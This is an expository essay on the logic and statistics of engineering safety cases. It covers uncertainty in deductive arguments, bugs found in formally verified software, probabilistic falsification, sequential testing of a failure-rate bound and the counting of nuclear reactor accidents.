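Even if every step of an argument is deductive, its conclusion inherits the doubt in its premises. Define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. The logician Ernest Adams studied how uncertainty passes through valid arguments, starting from a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Patrick Suppes (1966):

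U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise *n*)

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the probabilities that each is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is also no more than that sum.

A safety case with twenty premises, each with a probability of 0.99, therefore guarantees only that its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.80. Assuming that the premises are independent raises this minimum only slightly, because the probability that all twenty are true is then 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.82.

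In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine also state a partial converse. If the argument needs every one of its premises, the uncertainty of the conclusion can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. With a hundred premises, each with probability 0.99, the conclusion could be certain to be false. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, for example, each ticket has a 99 per cent probability of losing. But if ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100, then no ticket will win, which is impossible.

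Redundancy reduces the problem. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because one wrong answer could make that false. The conclusion that at least 600 are is much safer because it doesn't depend on any single answer.

Similarly, suppose a safety case has two lines of evidence that a valve will close, and either would be enough. If each is sound with probability 0.99, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most 0.01, whereas it could reach 0.02 if the argument needed both. Multiplying the two uncertainties to get 0.0001 is justified only if the lines of evidence fail independently. Adams and Levine regard independence assumptions as inductive. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but, without such an assumption, gives no assurance that its conclusion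 is probable.

In the owner's argument, line 7 follows from lines 5 and 6. If the owner gives each a probability of 0.95, the bound for the plant has a probability of at least 0.90. The figure for line 5 would be the owner's judgement, not the testers' 95 per cent confidence level.

### Should a safety case be deductive?

In 2015 Rushby proposed that each step in a safety case should rest either on evidence or on lower-level claims, called subclaims, but never on both. Steps that rest on evidence are necessarily inductive. Assessors weigh the evidence and, if it passes some threshold, treat the subclaim it supports as a "settled fact". The other steps must be deductive, so that the subclaims entail the claim above them. For the evidential steps, Rushby recommends asking how probable the evidence would be if the subclaim were true and how probable if it were false. He thinks these probabilities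 are easier to judge than the probability of the subclaim given the evidence. Line 4 of the owner's argument uses the same approach.

Rushby would make an inductive step in hazard analysis deductive by adding a subclaim. Engineers list the hazards they have found, show that the design deals with each one, and conclude that it deals with all hazards. This doesn't follow, because they may have missed some. Rushby adds the subclaim that the listed hazards are the only ones, which makes the step deductive. He insists that this is not a trick. Any doubt now concerns the evidence for the new subclaim, such as how the engineers searched for hazards and how well that method has worked before.

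In 2015, Rushby preferred deductive steps mainly because they make it clear what a reviewer has to check. The reviewer can check each step separately, asking only whether the subclaims entail the claim. Rushby also argues that nobody can measure the doubt in an inductive reasoning step. If the step is any good, adding some missing premise would make it deductive. Engineers who know anything about that premise would be irresponsible not to add it, and if they know nothing about it, they can't estimate how much it matters.

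One objection is that a list of premises can never be complete. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar problem for scientific laws. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but only if no one is hammering one end flat, nothing unyielding encases part of it, and so on without end. Someone could conclude that every reasoning step about the real world is inductive. Rushby replies that this would be philosophically purer but would give no one anything to act on, because the size of the unknown exceptions would still be unknown. He admits that claiming a list is complete is philosophical hubris, but thinks the claim provokes better criticism from reviewers. He leaves open whether his proposal would be feasible in practice.

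Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, accept that most safety arguments are inductive, because software specifications and designs are too complex and uncertain for proof. They are most concerned with standards that set a target failure rate for software and then, since nobody can measure such a low rate, require a careful development process instead. They see a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate. They cite a 2001 assessment by the safety engineer John McDermid, who found that his evidence, though inconclusive, did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates.

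Habli and colleagues propose narrowing the gap by arguing about the product as well as the process. In their example, an air-to-air missile has two differently built software components that guard against a premature launch. This diversity can reduce the failure rate itself, so it directly supports a claim about that rate. Tests and analysis of each component add confidence that it works as intended, and evidence about the process gives reason to trust the tests. The developer and the reader of the safety case still have to agree on how much confidence all this justifies, which is a subjective judgement.

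Rushby's method could make the argument from process to failure rate deductive by adding a subclaim that any software developed in this way meets the target. But McDermid's assessment is a reason to doubt that subclaim, so the step would be valid but the safety case would be no stronger. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because both accept that the doubt exists. Rushby wants the doubted subclaim written down so that someone has to support it with evidence.

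Rushby's methods for combining the subclaims are more open to criticism. His simplest option is to accept the top claim once every subclaim has passed its threshold. Twenty subclaims at 0.99 could all pass a demanding threshold, but by the uncertainty sum they would guarantee a probability of only 0.80 for the top claim. Another option is to multiply the probabilities, which he describes as conservative. For the same twenty subclaims this gives 0.82, slightly more than the guaranteed minimum, so it is conservative only if the subclaims are independent.

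Rushby's approach helps most after an incident. If all the reasoning steps are deductive and the top claim is false, then at least one subclaim that rests directly on evidence is also false, and investigators can check each of those subclaims. With inductive reasoning steps, every subclaim might be true even though the top claim is false. Line 5 of the owner's argument remains inductive under Rushby's approach, however, because it is an evidential step. If line 5 is the false subclaim, the investigators may find that the testers did everything right and that the system was one of the few bad ones that pass the tests.

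## Deciding what a failure can refute

A single failure is most informative when engineers have a proof that it could not happen. Suppose the designers of the shutdown system have proved that its software always sends the stop command within one second of two sensors reporting high pressure. One night the plant's recorder shows both sensors reporting high pressure and no command. If the proof were valid and all its premises were true, the software would have sent the command, so either the proof is invalid or at least one premise is false. Logicians call this inference from "if H then O" and "not O" to "not H" modus tollens. It is deductive and requires only one failure.

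### When a proved system fails

The designers still don't know where the fault is. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same problem in experiments in 1906. Physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, including some about their instruments. If the prediction fails, they know only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The designers' proof likewise has premises about how the compiler translates the program, how the sensors deliver their readings and whether the clock keeps time.

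Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are programs that run across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs that they meet their specifications. Code review and testing turned up 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Two were in specifications, and three were in the tools surrounding the proof checker. (The text puts the last number at four in one place, but the table of bugs lists three, which fits the total.)

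Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false premises about the system's environment. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's entire request. Sometimes it returned only part, and the server crashed. A Verdi server could also run out of stack memory while helping another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The code that overflowed the stack came from the verified part of the program, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

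The other bugs concerned what the developers had proved, or whether they had proved anything. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable IronFleet's protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification had never required that protection. IronFleet's developers did not consider this omission a bug, since they understood the specified property differently. When the prover crashed, one of IronFleet's build tools misread the output and reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood.

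Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking, but none of the 16 bugs they found was in the distributed protocols, the difficult part that the proofs were mainly about. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, and three research prototypes are a small sample. Still, the result is what one would expect if the proofs were sound but relied on some false assumptions.

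An invalid proof seems to be the less likely explanation for a failure when a machine has checked the proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines a compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. CompCert has still had bugs, some of which could have made it produce wrong code without warning. Coq, the program that checks the proof, has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé nevertheless consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would unknowingly use such a bug to prove something false about their compiler and that the mistake would survive both inspection and testing.

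### Why the step fails for probabilities

The same reasoning does not work for the owner's bound. If the bound is true, a failure on any given demand is very improbable, but one such failure does not by itself show that the bound is probably false.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that the probabilistic version of modus tollens is invalid and that nothing similar can replace it. He accepts a probabilistic version of modus ponens, the step from "if X then Y" and "X" to "Y". If Y is highly probable given X, and someone learns X and nothing else that bears on Y, that person should now consider Y highly probable.

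An outcome can be very improbable under a hypothesis without being evidence against it. Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets and Maria wins with her only ticket. If the lottery was fair, she had a one in a million chance, but it would be absurd to conclude that it was probably rigged, since the same reasoning would lead to that conclusion whoever had won. Sober's own example is drawing the seven of hearts, which has a probability of 1 in 52 if the deck is normal but gives no reason to think the deck is abnormal.

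Sober suspects that people forget this when the probabilities are small enough. He thinks the biologist Richard Dawkins made the same mistake, with a smaller number, when he proposed rejecting any theory of the origin of life that gives life on Earth a probability below 1 in 100 billion billion. Dawkins based this limit on the number of suitable planets in the universe.

The problem is general, because a theory that predicts many separate events well will usually give their exact combination a tiny probability. For example, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 1 in 7,400 chance of failing on demand 1,313 and on no other demand in its first 2,000. Every other record with one failure is just as improbable. But the chance of exactly one failure somewhere in the 2,000 demands is 27 per cent, twice the chance of none.

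Sober also rejects the weaker principle that an improbable event at least lowers the probability of the hypothesis that made it improbable. He uses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns. In the first, 2 per cent of the balls are white, and in the second, 0.0001 per cent are. Someone draws a white ball. That was improbable if the valet brought the first urn, but it is strong evidence that he did, because it was 20,000 times less probable with the second.

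Sober concludes that evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another. He relies on the Law of Likelihood, under which evidence favours H<sub>1</sub> over H<sub>2</sub> if and only if it is more probable under H<sub>1</sub> than under H<sub>2</sub>. For the shutdown system, exactly one failure in 2,000 demands is about five times as probable at a true rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 500, so it supports the bound for someone choosing between those two rates. It is also nearly four times as probable at 1 in 500 as at 1 in 100,000, so someone who had expected the system to be either superb or poor should take the same failure as evidence against the bound.

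Sober makes an exception for hypotheses that logically entail an observation. If the observation doesn't occur, the hypothesis is false whatever the alternatives are, so the designers didn't need a rival theory to know that something was wrong with their proof.

Sober's argument against a probabilistic modus tollens seems decisive. His claim that evidence is always comparative is more contentious, because the statistician R. A. Fisher's significance tests are meant to assess a hypothesis on its own. Fisher reasoned that after a result that is very improbable under the hypothesis, either something exceptionally rare has happened or the hypothesis is false. Sober accepts that this follows but denies that it is evidence against the hypothesis. Stephen Spielman, in *The Logic of Tests of Significance*, considers Fisher's reasoning widely misunderstood and more cogent than its critics think. The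 owner can mostly avoid this dispute, because the obvious alternatives to a failure-rate bound are all the rates above it.

### Rules for rejecting a probability

Karl Popper had run into the problem by 1934. He held that scientific theories must be open to refutation, but the probability statements scientists use all the time did not seem to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014), statistical hypotheses are probability distributions over possible data sets. If the true failure rate is anywhere strictly between 0 and 1, every possible record of successes and failures has a probability above zero. Even a system that failed on all 2,000 demands could have a true rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the record has a probability of 10<sup>−6,000</sup>, so nobody would believe the rate was 1 in 1,000, but the record does not logically contradict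 it.

Popper held that scientists must make a "methodological decision to regard highly improbable events as ruled out", as Genin (2022) recounts in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*. A physicist can then reject a hypothesis as "practically falsified", meaning that it is useless for prediction. Popper asked what entitles anyone to make this decision and where high improbability begins, but he was reluctant to name a number.

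A similar idea, Cournot's principle, goes back to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1843. In its usual modern form, it holds that an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Its defenders think this connects the mathematics of probability to the world. The words "in advance" let the principle rule out a lottery win by a particular person named before the draw without ruling out that somebody will win. The principle can't be literally true. If 1,000 plants each had a shutdown system exactly at the bound, about 17 of them would see six or more failures in their first 2,000 demands, even if every owner had singled out that event in advance. The principle works better as a rule about what to expect in a single case.

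The philosopher Donald Gillies tried to turn Popper's decision into an explicit falsifying rule, which he published in 1971. According to Genin, Gillies and Fisher shared the idea of picking a canonical event that is highly improbable if the hypothesis is true, and counting the hypothesis as falsified if that event occurs. For the owner's bound, the event could be six or more failures in 2,000 demands.

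The statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that many events are improbable enough, and that the rule doesn't determine which one to use. One engineer at the plant might pick six or more failures, and another might pick at least one failure between demands 1,001 and 1,040. Both events have a probability below 4 per cent if the system's failure rate is exactly at the bound. If the system fails once, on demand 1,020, only the second engineer declares the bound falsified, but if it fails six times, never between those two demands, only the first does. The philosopher Michael Redhead went further in 1974, arguing that rival rules could conflict on every possible sample. Max Albert replied that the solution is to recognise that measurements are discrete. That alone doesn't reconcile the two engineers, because they are already counting whole demands.

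Neyman and his colleague Egon Pearson had a better rule, which was to choose a falsifying event that is improbable if the hypothesis is true and as probable as possible if it is false. By this standard, the first engineer's rule is much better at catching a bad system. If the true failure rate is 1 in 200, five times what the owner allows, the system has a 93 per cent chance of failing six or more times in the first engineer's 2,000 demands, but only an 18 per cent chance of failing at least once in the second engineer's forty.

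Genin points out that typically no event does best against every alternative. An exception is when demands are independent and all carry the same risk. In that case, no rule with an equally small chance of wrongly rejecting the bound is better than counting failures, whatever the true rate above the bound. But if a technician left a valve half closed between demands 1,001 and 1,040, the second engineer's rule might catch the problem when the first engineer's did not. Gillies objected that Neyman and Pearson restrict the alternatives artificially, and assuming that all demands carry the same risk is such a restriction. An owner with good grounds for the assumption can use the better rule, but choosing that rule doesn't justify the assumption.

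### Which statistical claims are falsifiable

Genin does not try to find the right rule. He asks which statistical hypotheses are falsifiable in the first place, and takes encouragement from Redhead's remark that "Popper demands in science refutability, not refutation". In one of his definitions, which turn out to be equivalent, a hypothesis is falsifiable if, for every error limit α above zero, however small, there is a method of testing it that meets two conditions:

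- If the hypothesis is true, the chance of rejecting it is at most α at every sample size.
- If the hypothesis is false, the chance of rejecting it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

The model for refutation is a claim such as "all ravens are black". An observer who rejects it only on seeing a raven of another colour will never reject it wrongly, and will eventually reject it if there is such a raven to find. Statistical methods can't reduce the chance of error to zero, but they can make it as small as anyone likes.

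Genin proves that, under weak assumptions, the falsifiable hypotheses are exactly the closed sets in a standard topology on probability distributions. For a system with a single failure rate, a hypothesis is therefore falsifiable exactly when the set of rates satisfying it includes its boundary points. "At most 1 in 1,000" is falsifiable because it covers every rate from 0 up to and including 0.001. "Never fails" is also falsifiable, because it covers only the rate 0.

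"Sometimes fails" covers every failure rate above 0 but not 0 itself, so this set of rates is not closed. Nobody can falsify the claim, because a perfect system and one that fails once in a trillion demands will both run without failure for longer than anyone can watch. "More than 1 in 1,000" is not falsifiable either, but this matters less in practice because the difficulty arises only if the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is well below that, a long enough record will count against the claim as strongly as required.

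Genin also asks that a larger sample not make a test much worse, a condition some textbook tests fail. Suppose the owner rejects the bound whenever a record at least as bad as the one observed would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the true failure rate equalled the bound. Five failures are then enough for rejection after 1,960 demands, but six are needed after 2,000. If the true rate is 1 in 400, waiting for the extra forty demands lowers the chance of rejecting the bound from about 54 per cent to about 38 per cent. Genin proves that any hypothesis falsifiable by his first standard also has a test whose chance of correct rejection never drops by more than a chosen small amount as the sample grows.

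Genin's result settles whether the bound is a claim that evidence can count against, if the sampling is regular enough. It doesn't settle which α to use or whether six failures are enough. Genin also doesn't treat falsifiability as the test of a respectable hypothesis. Many hypotheses about causes fail his definition, and he thinks no one should call them unscientific for that reason.

### False conclusions and faulty arguments

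If a deductive argument has a false conclusion, it must have a false premise or an invalid step. A good inductive argument can have a false conclusion without any fault. This would be true of the owner's argument if the shutdown system were one of the few bad ones that pass 3,000 tests by luck.

The designers can infer from the missing stop command that their conclusion is false, and therefore that their argument has a fault. The owner can make neither inference, because a failure does not show that the bound is false, and a false bound would not show that anyone had argued badly.

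How much one failure in 2,000 demands settles therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | After one failure in 2,000 demands |
|---|---|
| The system never fails. | False |
| The system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. | May be true or false, and no finite record can contradict it |
| The system will fail at most five times in its first 2,000 demands. | True |
| The software always sends the stop command within one second of two sensors reporting high pressure. | False if the recorder shows both reports and no command in time; otherwise unaffected |

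"The system never fails" is a failure-rate bound of zero, the only such bound that a single failure refutes. The owner's tests could not have supported it, because 3,000 demands without a failure support a bound of 1 in 1,000 and nothing stricter at the same confidence. If a manager had told the public that the system never fails, the failure would refute the manager's claim but not the safety case.

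The last row is a reason to investigate even when the number of failures is unremarkable. One failure in 2,000 demands is well within the owner's bound, but the way the system failed may contradict something else the designers claimed to have proved in the safety case. The owner also cannot attribute a failure to chance just because chance could explain it. Good and bad inductive arguments can both have false conclusions, and the owner can only tell which kind this one is by checking the tests.

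### Whether an unrefutable claim is empty

If no record could contradict the bound, a sceptic may wonder whether the owner has claimed anything. Popper had this complaint about the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler. According to *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018), an extract from a book by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, he ranked these theories low because they were so flexible that their followers found confirmations everywhere. An owner who answered every failure by saying that rare events happen would be doing much the same.

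But the bound has consequences that those theories lacked. A system that meets it will fail no more than twice in 2,000 demands on average, and an insurer could set a premium on that basis. The bound also has content by Sober's standard, because some records are far more probable at the rates it permits than at higher ones. A record of no failures in 2,000 demands is nearly 300 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 300, while six failures are about 300 times as probable at the higher rate. By Genin's theorem, if the bound is false and the sampling assumptions hold, a suitable test will almost certainly reject it eventually.

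How long it takes to refute a false bound depends on how far the true rate exceeds it. If the true rate is 1 in 990, the owner could run the plant for its entire life and have no good reason to reject a bound of 1 in 1,000. This limitation is not very worrying, since the system is barely more dangerous than the owner claimed. It is more worrying when the bound is so low that nobody expects any failures, because the plant may close before the evidence can distinguish a good system from one a hundred times worse.

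A claim that looks as if a single event could refute it can also be empty, because no event could actually do so. In one of Chapar's example programs, Fonseca and colleagues found a check that repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial bugs, some unnoticed for years, in the specifications of code that others had already verified. To find them, the researchers looked for conditions that the verifier was supposed to check at the end of a function but that no run of the program could reach. Such a condition can't fail either, so passing it is no evidence about the code.

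People can also defend a proof by appealing to its assumptions. When Chapar's developers learned that lost and duplicated messages could break the guarantee they had proved, they replied that the guarantee holds if communication has the properties they had assumed. They were right, and they also suggested fixes. But if they had refused to say which networks have those properties, no failure on any network could have counted against the guarantee.

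The owner's bound has the same weakness until the owner decides what failure record would be bad enough to abandon it. Popper thought someone had to choose the cut-off because logic doesn't supply one, and Cournot's principle requires the owner to choose it before the demands arrive. An owner who waits until after the failures can always find an improbable pattern in them, or a cut-off that they narrowly miss.

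## Testing the operating record against the bound

The owner can choose a cut-off before the plant starts by calculating how likely a system exactly at the bound is to fail a given number of times. Rejecting the bound at the 5 per cent level takes six failures in 2,000 demands, because a system at the bound has a 0.053 chance of five or more failures but only a 0.017 chance of six or more. The same cut-off works for every rate the bound allows, because a system with a lower failure rate is less likely to fail six or more times.

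A record with fewer than six failures does not reject the bound, but it may not support it either. The owner can check whether the bound of 1 in 1,000 still holds with 95 per cent confidence by adding the 2,000 field demands to the 3,000 failure-free tests and recalculating the upper bound for all 5,000.

### Supported, unsupported and rejected

| Failures in the field | Chance of at least this many at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | 95 per cent bound from all 5,000 demands | Status of the claim |
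|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00060 | Supported |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.00095 | Supported |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.00126 | Unsupported |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.00155 | Unsupported |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.00183 | Unsupported |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.00210 | Unsupported |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.00237 | Rejected |

After one failure, the claim is still supported, because the new bound of 0.00095 is below 0.001. After two, the owner can no longer claim 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, although a system at the bound would produce two failures on average.

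The middle zone exists because the two calculations start from opposite assumptions. To support the claim, the owner assumes that the system is worse than 1 in 1,000 and shows that such a good record would then be unlikely. To reject it, a critic assumes that the system meets the bound and shows that such a bad record would then be unlikely. With two to five failures, neither succeeds, so the outcome depends on whether the owner or the critic had the burden of proof.

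An owner seeking permission to run a plant bears the burden of proof, since ONR's guide requires the operator to be able to verify the claims in a safety case. An owner with three failures therefore has to stop relying on the figure of 1 in 1,000 until there is more evidence for it. The owner can't defend the figure by arguing that the record is insufficient to reject it, because that would require the regulator to prove the system unsafe. If the owner sued the supplier for delivering a system worse than 1 in 1,000, the owner would presumably have to prove that it was worse, and the same three failures would not be enough to win.

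The burden of proof is easier to assign in the other two zones. While the record supports the claim, anyone who wants the owner to withdraw it needs a reason beyond the number of failures, such as how the system failed. Once the record justifies rejecting the claim, the owner has to show why the record is misleading before anyone should rely on the claimed figure again.

Adding the tests to the field record assumes that the system fails at the same rate in both. If it does, each failure has a 40 per cent chance of happening in the field, because 2,000 of the 5,000 demands came from there. The chance that every failure happens in the field is 16 per cent for two failures and less than 3 per cent for four. So after four failures in the field and none in testing, the owner has grounds to doubt that the tests resembled conditions in the plant. This is also why the rejection test uses only the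 field record. Six failures in 5,000 demands would look unremarkable at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but only because the total includes 3,000 failure-free tests, which may have covered the wrong mix of situations.

### A failure in the first few demands

Suppose the system fails on its twelfth demand in the plant. If the bound is true, the chance of any failure in the first 20 demands is at most 0.02, so an owner who had already decided to treat those 20 as a trial period would reject the bound. The combined test and plant record is one failure in 3,012 demands, which supports a bound of only about 1 in 630. If the system then runs without another failure, the record will support the original bound again by about the 1,740th plant demand.

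If the failure rate is constant, a single failure in 2,000 demands is the same evidence about that rate whenever it occurs. But at a constant rate, the failure would have only a 1 per cent chance of occurring in the first 20 demands, so its timing is some evidence that the rate was not constant. For example, an electrician may have wired a sensor wrongly during installation. The plant would then have been most dangerous in the first week, and the 3,000 tests could not have revealed the fault.

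### Looking after a failure, and looking repeatedly

People usually calculate a failure rate after something has failed, and this timing can inflate the estimate. Suppose a system's true failure rate is exactly at the bound, 1 in 1,000 demands, and its owner waits for the first failure and then divides one by the number of demands so far. The estimate will be 1 in 10 if the system first fails on the tenth demand and 1 in 3,000 if it first fails on the 3,000th. Over many such systems, the estimates average about 7 in 1,000, seven times the true rate, because early failures produce such large estimates.

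Selecting a plant because of its failures causes a similar problem. If 50 plants each have a system whose failure rate is exactly at the bound, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one will have six or more failures in 2,000 demands. A journalist who investigates only that plant will find a record that appears to show a failure rate above the bound. The remedy is to review all the plants, including those with no failures, on dates fixed in advance.

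When a claimed failure rate is far too low, it matters less if the test is done at a badly chosen moment. When Boeing sought certification for its 787, it estimated that the lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in every 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, according to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014). If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

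Reviewing the record often is good practice, but it invalidates the usual cut-offs. At the 5 per cent level, one failure within 51 demands is enough to reject the bound, as are two within about 355, three within about 820, and so on. An owner who checks after every demand has a new chance each time to reject the bound wrongly. For a system whose failure rate is exactly at the bound, the chance of rejection at some point in 2,000 demands is about 14 per cent, and rejection is eventually certain if the checks never stop.

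Checking the record repeatedly also gives a system more chances to qualify by luck. A system exactly at the bound has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure and so earning the claim. If the owner also lets it qualify later, with one failure in about 4,740 demands or two in about 6,300, its total chance of qualifying rises to about 9 per cent. An owner who keeps operating after an early failure until the record supports the claim again raises the chance in much the same way.

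The simplest remedy is to fix the number of reviews and divide the 5 per cent significance level among them. With ten reviews, each can use a level of 0.5 per cent, which at 2,000 demands means rejecting the bound after seven failures instead of six.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allow a check after every demand. The owner picks a rate that would be clearly unacceptable, say 1 in 250, and tracks how much better it explains the record than 1 in 1,000 does. After *n* demands with *k* failures, the ratio of the two probabilities is

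*R* = (0.004/0.001)<sup>*k*</sup> × (0.996/0.999)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

Each failure multiplies *R* by 4, and each success reduces it by about 0.3 per cent. The owner can reject the bound as soon as *R* reaches 20, because if the bound is true, the chance that *R* ever gets that high is at most 5 per cent, however long the plant runs. Three failures in the first 380 demands would be enough, but at 2,000 demands it would take seven. A single failure on the twelfth demand would raise *R* only to about 3.9.

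Confidence sequences do the same for bounds and intervals. The owner recalculates the interval after each demand, with at least a 95 per cent chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. This guarantee requires wider intervals. In one simple version, which starts by giving every rate from 0 to 1 equal weight, 3,000 demands without a failure support a bound of only about 1 in 270. Versions that give more weight to low rates support a tighter bound, but the owner has to choose one before seeing the record.

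### Counting accidents at nuclear reactors

The number of failures can be a matter of choice, as it is in the record of nuclear power. A common target is at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Proske's lecture slides trace it to a 1982 document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a 1988 document from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Raju estimates that the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 14,572 reactor-years by the Fukushima accident in 2011. If every reactor had exactly met the target, we would expect about 1.45 accidents over that time.

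The best-known accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Raju's list also includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, in which some fuel melted. The probabilities below are calculated assuming 14,500 reactor-years and independent accidents.

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many at the target |
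|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 0.18 |
| Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 4 | 0.06 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 5 | 0.016 |
| All on Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 0.004 |
| All on Raju's list, Fukushima as three | 8 | 0.0001 |

The three famous accidents are too few to reject the target at the 5 per cent level if each counts as one event, but enough if Fukushima counts as three. The NRC, the US regulator, compared several published analyses that count accidents differently in its answers to frequently asked questions about risk assessment. Kaiser counted three events, Lelieveld and colleagues counted four, and Cochran counted eleven, including accidents at experimental reactors. Their estimates for the world's power reactors range from about 2 to 8 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Kaiser's 95 per cent interval, roughly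 0.4 to 6 per 10,000, includes the target.

Raju thinks it is wrong to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contribute their operating years to the total. He is right if the aim is to estimate the average rate per reactor. But the probabilities in the table also require the accidents to be independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. When accidents come in clusters, a high total is more likely by chance. In the extreme case where every accident damaged three reactors, the chance of five or more damaged reactors at the target rate would be about 9 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent. The chance of eight or more would still be only about 1.3 per cent, so even in that case the full list is fairly strong evidence against the target.

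The full list, however, depends on what counts as core damage. Raju concedes that his list is "somewhat subjective", and says that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive record of such accidents. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel. The NRC's definition requires enough damage that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped. Past risk studies have defined core damage differently, some by the water level in the reactor and others by the temperature of the fuel. An analyst who chooses a definition after reading the list of accidents can therefore largely determine the result of the test.

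The choice of period also matters. The Three Mile Island accident happened before the target existed, and no one had claimed that its reactor met it. From the end of 1989 to Fukushima, reactors ran for about 9,500 reactor-years. Even if Fukushima counts as three accidents, the chance of three or more at the target rate is about 7 per cent. Most analyses also appeared just after an accident, when the record looks worst. According to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, 415 reactors were in operation in 2026. At about that number, the total is now around 21,000 reactor-years. If there have been no further accidents with core damage, the chance of five or more such accidents at the target rate has risen from 1.6 to about 6 per cent.

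The NRC mainly objects that all these estimates treat reactors as exchangeable, although designs, sites and regulations differ and have improved over time. Its risk studies find more than tenfold differences among American boiling-water reactors alone. Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, uses American presidents to illustrate the problem. Assassins killed four in 211 years, an average risk of 1.9 per cent a year, but nobody should take that as the risk to a modern president.

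Differences between reactors are a good reason not to use the world average to predict accidents at a particular plant, but they do not save the claim that every reactor met the target. If each reactor had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the expected number of accidents would be at most 1.45, however much the reactors differed. Rejecting that claim would not show which reactors were worse than 1 in 10,000. American reactors had one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, which is unremarkable because reactors exactly at the target would have about a 32 per cent chance of at least one accident over that period.

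Raju's own argument is about much stricter claims. The French company Areva estimated a core-damage frequency of about 7 per 10 million reactor-years for its new EPR reactor. At that rate, even three accidents in the whole historical record would have a probability of about 1 in 5 million, so it makes no practical difference whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Such estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of components into a rate for the whole plant. Raju concludes that the record contradicts the method's predictions.

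But no EPR was among the reactors that had accidents, so the NRC's objection applies here. Raju answers with a model in which safety improves exponentially, by at most a factor of 50 over the industry's history, and still finds a probability of about 1 in 100 billion or less that Areva's figure is right. Even with the full 50-fold improvement, the latest accident rate would be only about 12 times lower than the historical average, while Areva's figure is more than 500 times lower than the average Raju observed. The probability is therefore so low partly because the model caps the improvement. The record does show that reactors in general were far less safe than Areva's figure implies, and anyone who claims that a new design is that much safer needs evidence about the design.

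The NRC holds that an accident does not by itself show that a risk assessment was wrong. It recommends comparing how the accident happened with the assessment's event sequences. It also accepts that a large gap between worldwide statistics and calculated risks can be a useful reason to re-examine the methods.

### When light use hides a bad system

A short operating record may not reject the bound even when the system fails far more often than the bound allows. After 100 demands, the owner needs two failures to reject a bound of 1 in 1,000. A system that fails on 1 demand in 100, ten times the permitted rate, has a 74 per cent chance of producing fewer than two failures in that record. If the plant needs an emergency stop once a year, collecting 100 demands would take a century.

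Raju complains that officials made this mistake about India's reactors, which had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident. An Indian prime minister called their safety record impeccable. Raju points out that reactors averaging one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years would have a good chance of the same record (about 67 per cent). By the rule of three, 394 accident-free reactor-years support a bound of only about 1 in 130 per reactor-year at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the international target would take about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years. A 1975 US government study similarly called it significant that reactors of the types it examined had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. The study put the risk at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but reactors with twenty times that risk would have had an 82 per cent chance of the same record.

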